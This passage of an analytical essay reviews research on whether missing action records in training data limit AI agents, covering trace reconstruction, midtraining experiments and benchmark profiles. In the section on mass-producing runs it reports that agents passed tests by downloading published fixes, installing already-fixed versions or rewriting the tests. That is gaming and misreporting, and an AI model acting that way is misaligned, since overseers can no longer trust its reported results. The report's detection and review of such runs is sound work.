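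The test is useful because it compares finished code with a record of someone building the same software projects. If finished work obscures what a model needs to learn, the model should learn more from the record. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training software agents, similarly argues that training on static snapshots of code, even at massive scale, leaves models unprepared for step-by-step development work.

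### How the reconstruction works

Zeng and colleagues collected about 300,000 projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, leaving out very short and very long ones. They gave each project to a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which wrote a history for it. In the history, a main agent plans the project and sub-agents write one file each. The model wrote the whole history, including the agents' thoughts, their tool calls and the tools' outputs, without any agents being run.

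In the paper's calculator example, the history begins with a user's request for the program. One sub-agent writes the file of arithmetic functions. Another then opens the file, finds a function called "add", decides to call it with 2 and 3 and print the result, and writes the main script. The main agent checks that every file in its plan exists, then stops.

A model that invents a project's history may also invent the project's contents. To limit this, the researchers gave the model each project's actual folder structure, the links between its files, and an outline of the classes and functions in each file. When a sub-agent reads or writes a file in the generated history, they also replaced the model's version of the text with the file's actual content, but the sub-agent's thoughts are still invented.

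The researchers then refined the thoughts by measuring how well they prepared a model for the real code. The measure is perplexity:

PPL(x | z) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here x is the real code, T is its length in tokens, and z is the reasoning that comes before it. The expression inside the brackets is the ordinary pretraining loss, with the reasoning added to the context. Lower perplexity means the reasoning makes the code easier to predict. For each step of reasoning, a model proposed two rewrites, and the researchers kept the better one only if it lowered the perplexity. They did this three times, and the sub-agents' thinking grew from about 900 tokens per project to 2,300.

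Finally, they joined the pieces into one document in chronological order and applied loss masking to the tool replies. When a sub-agent opens the calculator's functions file, the student model has to predict the decision to open the file and the script that follows, but it only reads the "add" function in the reply. It is still trained to produce that function, because it has to predict the code at the earlier point where a sub-agent writes it.

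### What the traces leave out

These traces contain a goal, observations, actions and results, but few corrections. The sub-agents can read and write files but cannot run them. The real code also replaces every draft, so each file is in its final form on the first attempt. A person writing the calculator might misspell the name of the functions file, see an error message and fix it. Zeng and colleagues include debugging among the steps missing from finished code, but their method mainly restores planning and reading.

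The traces also contain hindsight. The model that writes the thoughts is given the finished code, although it is instructed to reason as if it could not see it. A thought also scores better on perplexity when it reveals the code. In one of the paper's examples, the thought before a database script starts as a list of seven general steps. After two rounds of refinement, it includes the exact page title and pattern for printing each row. Some of these details may come from the project's requirements, but a student model trained on such thoughts could learn to turn a very detailed plan into code without learning how to arrive at the plan.

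### Traces against raw code

Zeng and colleagues trained the student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on another 20 billion tokens. The mixture was 70% general text and 18% a fixed set of code repositories. The remaining 12%, about 2.4 billion tokens, differed between versions of the model. One version received the raw code of the collected projects, another the unrefined traces, and a third the refined traces.

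Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the trace model was probably trained on fewer projects because traces are longer. A project averages 4,866 tokens as raw code and 12,083 as a refined trace. At those lengths, 2.4 billion tokens could hold refined traces of about 200,000 projects. The raw code of all 300,000 projects would fill only about 1.5 billion tokens, so the raw-code model was probably trained on some projects more than once. This makes the comparison a fairly demanding test of the traces.

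To test agent skills, the researchers used *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that have not yet had post-training and cannot reliably carry out long tasks. It turns successful task runs into short questions, 3,727 about software and 2,255 about web research. In one type, the model reads about a software fault and the first steps of its repair, then chooses the next plan. The wrong options are plans from later in the same repair. In another type, the model writes the next command.

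Qin and colleagues found that base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with how well the post-trained versions repaired real software, while scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs correlated only weakly. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable early indicator of agent ability. But each question about the next step supplies a successful history, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

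The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Raw code | Unrefined traces | Refined traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.94 | 61.94 | 60.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.18 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
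| APTBench average | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |

Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model trained on refined traces solved 61 and the model trained on raw code solved 57. Zeng and colleagues give one score per model without a margin of error, and a difference of four problems could easily come from chance.

Finished code helped much more than converting it into refined traces. A comparison model trained on a standard mixture, without the collected projects, scored 16.46% on HumanEval. Using the projects' raw code raised the score by 18 points, and converting that code into refined traces added another 2.4. The result shows that a model can learn a lot from finished work, although finished code should be especially helpful on HumanEval because the test asks for short functions like those in the training data.

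The APTBench gains are also small. Compared with raw code, each kind of trace raised nine of the 13 subtask scores, so the benefit may be real. The largest gain from unrefined traces was in choosing the next plan for a repair, where the score rose from 37.04% to 40.74%, or nine more correct answers out of 243. But on choosing an overall plan for a research report, the score fell from 16.11% with raw code to 13.42% with unrefined traces and 10.40% with refined ones. This drop weakens the case for a method that mainly adds planning, although planning a report differs from planning a program.

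Some subtasks were too hard to be informative. When asked which of four sections of a program was faulty, all three models scored about 24%, roughly what guessing would give. Zeng and colleagues suggest that unrefined thoughts are better for learning whole workflows and refined ones for learning detailed implementation, but the differences are so small that chance explains them at least as well.

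### The steps or the teacher?

Programmers wrote the raw code, but a capable language model wrote the thoughts and plans in the traces. Training on that model's text is distillation, which might have helped even if the text had contained no steps.

The models trained on the reconstructed steps could probably learn a good deal from the model that wrote them. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 41.6% on the software questions and 45.6% on the research questions. Zeng and colleagues' Llama models averaged about 30% across both.

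To separate the two effects, researchers could have the same Qwen model write explanations of the same projects. For the calculator, it might explain what each function does and how the two files fit together, without describing how they were built. The explanations would include the real code and make up the same 12% of the mixture. If the traces still produced a better agent than the explanations did, the restored steps would probably be the cause. If the explanations worked equally well, the teacher's knowledge or writing would be the likelier cause.

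Another control would be to have the Llama model write its own traces, so that it could not learn from a stronger teacher. If training on those traces still worked better than training on raw code, that would be strong evidence against distillation as the explanation. A failure to beat raw code would be harder to interpret, because a weaker model might write poor traces. Zeng and colleagues' comparison includes neither control.

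### Adding thoughts to ordinary documents

Adding thoughts to training text has produced much larger gains in mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a language model to write out how an expert might think through web documents. They appended each set of thoughts to its document and trained a new 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the combined text. For comparison, they trained a second model on 100 billion tokens of the original documents.

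The model trained with thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents as the other model, but it scored higher on GSM8K (50.1% compared with 19.2%) and MATH (21.8% compared with 9.1%). After both models had the same fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens of reasoning examples, it still scored higher on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition (35.2% compared with 1.0%). At least in mathematics, then, later training on good examples did not make up for what the earlier data lacked.

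But these thoughts show someone studying a finished text, not how anyone produced it. Because they come after the text, they cannot help the model predict it. Their benefit may come mainly from demonstrating the kind of written reasoning that scores well on mathematics tests. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a variation in which a teacher model inserts thoughts between passages of the original text. These thoughts can help the model being trained predict the next passage, as the thoughts in Zeng and colleagues' traces do.

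Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on thoughts written by one of two other models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it in the same way. The smaller model's thoughts led to better scores on six of eight tests and equal scores on another. This is some evidence against distillation, because a student that simply absorbed its teacher's ability should usually have gained more from the larger model. It does not rule distillation out, because both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and could have passed on its habits.

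### The thoughts behind finished writing

The perplexity search in Zeng and colleagues' method comes from work on essays, stories and professional documents. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) generated a plan for each finished text, then revised the plan one part at a time to make the text easier to predict. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 plans produced this way, together with public reasoning data.

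On a writing benchmark scored by another language model, the full model did better in all six areas than a version trained only on the public data. In advertising and marketing, the score rose from 62.78 to 72.29. The gains in the other areas ranged from 7.3 points in education to 12.9 in literature and the arts. If the restored thoughts caused these gains, finished advertisements also leave out something useful to a writer, and a model does not learn everything it needs by imitating them. However, the judge rated the quality of the writing, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

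The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts, because removing the 20,000 traces also removed the finished writing attached to them. The weaker version therefore had fewer examples of good prose. A fair control would keep the prompts and finished texts and remove only the thoughts. The search itself had a clearer but smaller effect. With unrefined thoughts, the advertising score was 70.13.

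Wang, Que and colleagues used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to write the thoughts, so their method is distillation in the broader sense, and the same objection applies to its results. They present it as an alternative to distillation because it works backwards from existing texts and does not ask a leading commercial model to solve each task.

### From tutorials and facts to actions

Tutorials already contain an ordered list of steps, so less of the process is missing. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collects tutorials from the web and converts them into tasks with step-by-step instructions, which an agent then follows on real websites. This produces web-agent traces at scale without paying people to demonstrate each task. The responses come from the websites rather than being generated by a model, so the traces can show what happens when an instruction no longer matches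 the page.

*AutoSurfer* (2026), a later method for exploring websites, points out that this approach works only where someone has written a tutorial. People tend to write tutorials for common tasks on popular sites, so records of rarer work would still be missing.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with text that may contain no procedure. To train their web-research agent, AgentFounder, they collect facts about a person, place or organisation and have a language model turn them into a question that requires research. One example combines facts about visitor numbers at the Louvre, a bedbug outbreak in Paris, and aircraft orders at the 2025 Paris air show. The question describes the air show indirectly and asks which buyer placed equal numbers of firm orders and options. The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.

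A model then writes an analysis of such a question and proposes the first action, such as a web search. Nobody runs the search, which saves money but leaves the example without the tool's output. Another model checks whether the proposed action would be likely to find the facts behind the question. Only half of the original proposals were sound. Filtering raised this to 82%, so almost one in five remaining examples still contained a poor first action.

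Su and colleagues midtrained a Qwen model on about 50 billion tokens of this material, fine-tuned it on agent tasks, and compared it with the same base model after fine-tuning alone. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the score rose from 26.9% to 31.4% in English and from 29.8% to 37.0% in Chinese. On the text-only part of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it rose from 67.0% to 72.8%, or six more tasks out of 103. The full AgentFounder recipe, which adds material made from recorded agent runs, raised average scores by about six points across three sets of fine-tuning data.

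As the researchers increased the full mixture from zero to 315 billion tokens, the average share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose by 8.0 percentage points. The first 15 billion tokens accounted for 3.8 of those points. This suggests that action data can be useful even when it makes up a tiny fraction of a model's training text.

The comparison with fine-tuning alone cannot show whether the synthetic actions caused the gains. The base model in that comparison received no midtraining, so the gains could also come from the facts used to create the actions or from the 50 billion extra tokens of training. A control model would need the same amount of midtraining on those facts in ordinary prose, followed by the same fine-tuning.

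## Do recorded agent runs, added before fine-tuning, make better agents?

Adding agent runs at midtraining makes better agents, but the gain can be small once every model has had the same fine-tuning. In the most informative experiment, by Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, the runs raised the share of software faults an agent repaired by three percentage points in the standard test and by about eleven points when the agent had to use other sets of tools. A model that skipped midtraining still repaired about 60% of the faults in the standard test, so later training can make up for much of what pretraining lacks.

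### NVIDIA's mixture

Singhal and colleagues midtrained two Nemotron models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Pull requests made up 40.8% of the tokens, whole software repositories 20% and agent runs 10%. Another 20% was repeated from pretraining so that the models would keep their existing abilities. The rest was long documents (5%), diffs (3%) and logs (1.2%).

Almost every document fit whole in a 256,000-token passage. For the repositories, the team kept only projects in which enough of the files used code from one another (at least a fifth for most programming languages) and placed connected files next to each other. So the model had to predict code that depended on something tens of thousands of tokens earlier, as an agent must when it works on a large program.

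The team saved its best agent runs for fine-tuning and put the rest, including runs by older teacher models, into midtraining. It masked the loss on tool replies, such as test logs and file listings, so that the model was not trained to predict them. When the team left the replies unmasked in an early trial, the finished agent repaired 27.5% of faults instead of 37.8%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting long, noisy replies takes capacity away from learning what the agent should do.

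### What the traces added

The main experiment compared three versions of the smaller model. One skipped midtraining. The other two each had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, one with agent runs in the mixture and one without. All three then had the same fine-tuning on about 430,000 agent runs, most of them generated by GLM-5.2, another developer's model.

The team used three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real bugs in Python projects, and software tests check whether each fix works. SWE-bench Multilingual uses the same format for 300 bugs in other programming languages. Terminal-Bench has 89 varied command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved per attempt.

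| Fine-tuning | Midtraining | Verified | Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion tokens | None | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| 33 billion tokens | Without traces | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| 33 billion tokens | With traces | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| 100 billion tokens | None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| 100 billion tokens | Without traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| 100 billion tokens | With traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

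After the longer fine-tuning, traces account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points that midtraining added on Verified, and 2.5 of the 3.7 points on Multilingual. Traces made up about 10 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the model midtrained without traces did worse than the one that skipped midtraining, but each task there is worth more than a point, so the 6.6-point benefit of traces is a difference of about six tasks.

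Partial traces such as pull requests and diffs seem to have helped little. The mixture without recorded agent runs consisted largely of pull requests and also included diffs, yet it added less than a point on Verified. Diffs did teach a model to track a file's changes in a separate trial of 10 billion tokens. A model trained on a mixture that was half diffs reconstructed a file exactly from its edit history 29.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a model trained without them. But this skill apparently isn't enough to make a model much better at finding and repairing a fault.

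The exact size of the trace effect is uncertain because the team trained each version only once. The team later retested two of the fine-tuned models with five attempts per task instead of three. The one that skipped midtraining scored 61.2% on Verified and the one midtrained with traces scored 63.2%, a gap of 2.0 points, down from 3.8. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

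Longer training gave similar results. Midtraining on 500 billion tokens, again followed by the full fine-tuning, raised Verified from 60.7% to 64.5% and Multilingual from 55.8% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the Verified gain came in the first 100 billion tokens. These runs started from a version of the model that had already been trained on long passages, so their starting scores differ slightly from those in the table.

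The larger model improved most clearly on DeepSWE, a harder set of long programming tasks written from scratch. Its score rose from 11.7% to 15.7% after 280 billion tokens of midtraining, though DeepSWE scores vary by about two points from run to run. Of the tests, DeepSWE best represents the long work that the data explanation is about. The model's score on Verified rose only from 72.9% to 74.3%, and its scores fell by one point on Multilingual and two on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of Verified. The team did not midtrain a version of the larger model without traces, so the DeepSWE gain could have come from pull requests or repositories.

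### Why skipping midtraining costs so little

A score of about 60% without midtraining looks like strong evidence against the claim that missing action records hold agents back. NVIDIA's pretraining data contained almost no agent interactions, and the model still became good at repairing software.

But before the test, that model was fine-tuned for 100 billion tokens on a collection of agent runs, about ten times the number of trace tokens in the other model's midtraining. The experiment therefore compares using traces in both midtraining and fine-tuning with using them only in fine-tuning. Every model trained on traces, so the result cannot show how good an agent would be without them.

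The result does count against the narrower claim that a scarcity of action records during *pretraining* leaves a lasting and serious handicap. If developers can fill most of the gap afterwards, the composition of the web matters less for the finished agent than it would have to for the strong reading to be true.

The two fine-tuning budgets give mixed evidence on the weak reading, under which early traces provide only a head start. With more fine-tuning, the traces' advantage shrank from 8.4 points to 2.5 on Multilingual but grew from 1.8 to 3.0 on Verified. On DeepSWE, the larger model's overall gain from midtraining fell from 6.0 points to 4.0, and the midtrained model did about as well after 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning (12.4%) as the model without midtraining did after 100 billion (11.7%). Both DeepSWE results fit a head start, but the remaining four points may not be temporary, because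 the team found that the longer fine-tuning was already close to the point where more of it stops helping.

Reinforcement learning might close the rest of the gap. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of it on the two versions of the smaller model they had retested. The midtrained one began 2.0 points ahead on Verified and ended 2.6 ahead, but neither version improved, so this is weak evidence of what a full course of reinforcement learning would do. The team also did not try using the midtraining tokens for more pretraining or more fine-tuning instead.

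### Working with unfamiliar tools

A language model acts through a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Harnesses differ, for example, in their tool names and the format they require for file-edit requests. The Verified scores above come from one harness, OpenHands, and the benefit of traces looks much larger in others.

In five other harnesses, the smaller model without midtraining averaged 45.8% on Verified, 14 points below its score in OpenHands. Midtraining raised the average to 47.8% without traces and to 59.0% with them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, the score rose from 42.1% to 61.1%. The larger model showed the same pattern. With the shorter fine-tuning and 65 billion tokens of midtraining, it gained 0.6 points in OpenHands and an average of 8.6 in the others.

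The traces came from more than ten harnesses, so the model may have improved simply by becoming familiar with them. An early snapshot of the collection names three of the five test harnesses, Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code. It does not name the other two, Pi and Hermes, although some runs had a generic or unknown label. The model gained 14.2 points in Pi and 6.7 in Hermes, so it probably learned something more general than the conventions of particular harnesses. Training a model on traces from a single harness would have helped to separate the two effects, but Singhal and colleagues did not do this.

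Other developers have found that the format of tool use matters a lot. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next in which traces from one harness transferred poorly to others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and online research, found that mismatched formats for tool requests substantially harmed agents. Its developers converted their traces to a single structure. They also found that fine-tuning on agent runs alone made interaction worse, and mixing in general instructions produced better agents.

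This makes it harder to use such experiments as evidence about missing human records. The router buyer's log shows someone testing a guess and dropping it, but it contains no correctly formatted request to a file editor. If much of the benefit of agent traces comes from their format, then even a large number of honest repair diaries on the web would not have provided that part of the benefit.

### Results from other developers

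Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found a larger effect in *TrajLong*. They midtrained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 billion tokens, of which 10 billion came from agent traces and 30 billion from a fixed background of code, books, web pages and similar text. Every version then had the same fine-tuning. Their own method turned the traces into long-document exercises, such as working out what a file contained after a series of edits.

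| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Background and search traces | 50.3 | 31.4 |
| Background and coding traces | 52.4 | 34.4 |
| Background and both kinds | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| The same, with tool replies masked | 53.2 | 33.9 |
| Background and exercises made from traces | 54.4 | 36.4 |

Midtraining on both kinds of trace raised the Verified score by 11.5 points, about three times NVIDIA's gain. However, the model that skipped midtraining also missed the 30 billion tokens of background text and the practice with long passages. The comparison lacks a version midtrained on 40 billion tokens of background text alone, which would show how much those contributed. This omission is more serious because the model midtrained on search traces, which recorded online research, scored within about two points of the one midtrained on coding traces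 at repairing software. Either the habits of working through a long task carry over between quite different jobs, or the background text produced much of the gain.

Masking the tool replies barely changed the Verified score and slightly lowered the Pro score, which conflicts with NVIDIA's ten-point result. Peng and colleagues had first cleaned up the replies' content and formatting, so their data may have been less noisy than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's rule may therefore apply mainly to raw traces.

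Peng and colleagues also replaced 30% of the usual fine-tuning data with their exercises. Without any midtraining, this raised the Pro score from 24.2% to 31.1%, more than half of the midtrained version's improvement. Much of the value of traces may thus come from training on them at any stage.

Some other developers report high scores without isolating the effect of the traces. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) midtrained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 150 billion tokens. About 70 billion came from real code changes, and the rest came from four passes over about 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interaction. Performance rose steadily as they increased the total from 50 billion tokens to 150 billion, but the amount of each kind of data increased at the same time.

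Kimi-Dev's later training is more revealing. Yang and colleagues first taught the model to repair software through a fixed routine of separate tasks: finding the faulty file, writing a change and writing a test. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 public agent runs, after which it solved 48.6% of Verified while choosing its own steps. Apparently, a model can learn many of the component skills separately and needs relatively few complete runs to combine them.

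*daVinci-Dev* describes the opposite approach, which keeps the parts of a job together. Its developers arranged 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests in the order an agent would work, with the problem first, then the relevant files, then the edits in sequence. They added 3.1 billion tokens of runs, both successful and failed, in which an agent received real test results. Their 72-billion-parameter model reached 58.5% on Verified. The recipe also beat Kimi-Dev's when both used the same base model and harness, despite using less than half as much midtraining. This is reasonable evidence for keeping the sequence intact, though the two recipes also differ in their choice of projects and use of real runs.

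*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open agent model trained on more than a million agent runs in a process that included continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ROME scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% on Terminal-Bench. These scores show that the whole process works, but not how much each stage contributed.

Phone agents may not need complete runs before fine-tuning. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that the phone maker vivo trained on real phones. Continued pretraining used single steps, each a screenshot paired with an action, including steps from failed runs. A correct tap on the settings icon is still a useful example if the agent later gets lost in a menu. Fine-tuning used complete runs that had succeeded or that the team had repaired. The finished model scored 84.9 on AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone tasks.

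### Limits on adding more traces

Singhal and colleagues kept traces to between 10% and 15% of the mixture because they worried that a mixture made mostly of traces would act like more fine-tuning. Several studies had found that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether a larger share of traces has this effect. They have since expanded their collection from 39 billion tokens to about 90 billion.

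Midtraining can also weaken some of a model's other abilities. The smaller Nemotron model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test fell from 79.7% to 61.7% after 100 billion tokens at the learning rate the team preferred for agent skills. A lower rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but produced smaller agent gains. The team measured the drop before fine-tuning, which might reverse some of it.

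Traces written by a stronger model raise the same distillation objection as reconstructed histories. NVIDIA's comparison does not resolve it, because removing the traces also removes the stronger model's writing. The fine-tuning data also came largely from a capable teacher model, which probably narrows the difference without eliminating it.

Developers also lack a low-compute way to tell whether a mixture is working. Singhal and colleagues tracked four measures on models before fine-tuning, including how well the models predicted the important turns in agent traces. All four improved with midtraining, but none followed the final agent scores closely enough to guide decisions. *No Second Run*, by the developers of 801-30B-A3B, reports a similar problem with general tests. The rankings of late pretraining checkpoints before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.44.

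This is a reason for caution about the experiment with reconstructed project histories, which relied on APTBench to measure agent skill. However, NVIDIA's team did not use APTBench, so its finding does not directly contradict the strong correlation that Qin and colleagues reported.

### Agents now produce the missing records

Agents can now produce action traces in large numbers. The 801-30B-A3B team turned 220,000 of 260,000 pull requests into tasks, each with a working copy of the software, instructions and tests. Agents did much of this preparation. Other agents then attempted the tasks in nine harnesses, producing about 2 million runs. The team kept 1.1 million of these, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. The kept runs averaged about 91,000 tokens, more than twice the average in NVIDIA's collection.

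Small and medium-sized open models produced these runs, so the team did not need a leading commercial model as a teacher. After 6.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, 801-30B-A3B scored 69.0% on Verified. Its developers also compared it with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model with the same architecture, by fine-tuning both on the same data. On SWE-bench Pro, 801-30B-A3B scored 43.4% and the Qwen model scored 8.8%. This large gap shows that the stages before fine-tuning can matter a lot. It does not isolate the effect of the agent runs, because the two models differed in all of their pretraining data and the developers did not train a version without the runs.

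*IQuest-Q1* describes producing agent runs on a similar scale. Its developers built more than a million tasks from code repositories, ran an agent on each and kept the runs that were valid and complete. They used ordinary technical documents to broaden the range of tasks.

Failed runs can become training data too. Vivo's team has a teacher model correct a single wrong step, with people as a fallback. It can also rewrite the request to match what the agent achieved. For example, if a user asked for a language pack and then for voice translation, but the agent only downloaded the pack, removing the second half of the request turns the record into a successful run.

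Mass-producing agent runs introduces its own errors, because an agent can pass a test without doing the job. The 801-30B-A3B team found agents that downloaded the published fix, installed a version of the program that already contained it, or rewrote the tests. Training on such runs would teach a model to cheat. The tasks can also be faulty, for instance when a test requires a function name that isn't in the instructions. The team used agents to find runs with suspicious behaviour and flag them for review.

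Traces are unusually easy to produce for software because automated tests can check a million repairs overnight. It is harder for a program to check whether a consultant's report was sound or a negotiation went well. Vivo's benchmark for phone tasks uses several model judges, and people decide the cases where the verdicts differ, which is slower and less certain than running a test. The supply of good traces may therefore stay uneven across kinds of work even as the total grows.

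Developers used models trained on corpora with very few action traces to build the first agents capable of producing useful runs, presumably with help from human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The scarcity of action traces in web text may have delayed capable software agents or made them more expensive, but it did not prevent developers from building them.

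## Do other explanations fit the capability profile better?

The ease of checking results explains agents' abilities better than missing action records do, but it does not explain models' skill at persuasion. Agents do best where a program can easily check their results, even in mathematics, where published text omits most of the process. Models are very good at persuasion even though it is slow and expensive to check. Agent ability has also grown much faster since 2025 than web text could have changed, so the data explanation now depends on what developers add to that text.

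### The profile in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the horizon's current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

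The growth rate is better established than the horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test suite contained few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

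Agents are less dependable in everyday research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI figures, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

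Models are weaker still at work that depends on judgment. METR's November 2026 update added tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Persuasion is at the other end of the profile, with AI ahead of champion debaters and professional canvassers.

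### Three rivals

One alternative explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models strongest at tasks that are easy to check. It needs a score for every attempt. A program can run a software test in seconds, but finding out whether a new research direction works may take months.

Another explanation is that errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair a mistake completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). By contrast, a message can contain a weak sentence and still persuade its reader.

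The last explanation is that part of the unevenness comes from the standards people use to score models. A model gets credit in persuasion experiments for moving the average opinion by a few points, but an agent that completes nine tenths of a repair usually fails the test.

### How much do standards and errors explain?

METR's scoring does slightly disadvantage agents, because it calculates the human time for a task from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which equals between five weeks and two months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Different standards also cannot easily explain why models finish week-long software tasks but score philosophical arguments less well than people, since METR uses human performance as the reference in both cases.

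The simplest version of the error explanation makes a prediction that OpenAI's figures contradict. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it completes a fraction s of tasks that last t minutes, it should complete this fraction of tasks that last T minutes:

P(T) = s^(T/t)

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with a projection from benchmark scores. The projected horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. OpenAI's agents therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. With s = 0.8 and t = 12, the formula predicts that they should finish 11% of two-hour tasks and 1% of four-hour tasks. The reported success rate for tasks of two to four hours is 46%.

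Success thus falls much more slowly with task length than it would if mistakes simply accumulated. Either agents repair many of their mistakes, or much of the failure comes from problems present at the start, such as an unclear request. People may also have rescued some of the longer tasks, which would make the agents look better at recovering than they are. Naam also discusses the possibility that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible.

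METR's argument-scoring task raises a different problem for the error explanation. Scoring an argument takes few actions, so errors have little chance to build up, yet the models still did worse than people.

Accumulated errors also do not compete directly with the data explanation. The formula does not hold for an agent that notices a failed step and tries another, and corrections are what published text most often omits from a record. If those missing corrections made early agents bad at recovery, the data imbalance would have caused failure through accumulated errors. Rewards are therefore the most useful of the three rival explanations to test against the data explanation.

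### Comparing fields

The table compares six fields on how much of the process people publish, how much effort it takes to check a result, and how well AI does.

| Field | Public records of process | Cost of checking | AI performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Many partial traces | Low where tests exist | Finishes week-long benchmark tasks |
| Using apps on a screen | Few | Moderate | Good on everyday phone tasks |
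| Robotics | Very few | High outside simulators | Well behind software |
| Mathematics | Few, because papers omit the search | Low for formal proofs | Solves open research problems |
| Open-ended research | Some code and reviews | High | Produces papers that experts reject |
| Persuasion | Many finished texts, few measured effects | High, because it takes people | Beats champion debaters |

Software has both plentiful partial traces and cheap automatic tests, so its position at the top of the agent fields supports both explanations equally.

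Computer use has fewer records, but benchmark designers have found ways to check results automatically. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent succeeds at a messaging task on AndroidWorld only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives ByteDance's agent a score of 73.3 on AndroidWorld in 2025. Vivo's newer phone agent scored 84.9.

An agent needs an environment to practise in as well as a way to check its results. ByteDance's team ran several thousand virtual machines for its agent, and it describes such environments as fragile, resource-intensive and prone to crashes. A software test usually needs only a copy of the project and a command line. This difference could explain why progress has been slower on screen-based work than on software, even if people had published equally good records of both.

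The same agent's results in browser games are a somewhat better test. Games produce a score during play, while text about them consists more of reviews and guides than of records of every move. After reinforcement learning, the agent averaged about 60% of human performance across 15 games, 2.4 times the score of OpenAI's computer-use agent and 2.8 times that of Anthropic's. Automatic scores apparently helped the agent learn skills that few people had written down. But the rival agents may have had no practice in those games, and the agent still scored well below humans.

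Both explanations predict slow progress in robotics. Someone who folds a towel does not write down the force of each finger, and a video does not show it. A failed attempt by a robot takes real time, may break something, and often requires a person to reset the scene.

A simulator can reward a legged robot for staying upright and covering ground, and researchers have trained robots to walk this way without recordings of people controlling each joint. Soft and unfamiliar objects are harder to simulate, and robots that handle them have depended more on human demonstrations. This pattern slightly favors the reward explanation, although walking may also be a simpler skill than handling these objects.

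### Mathematics

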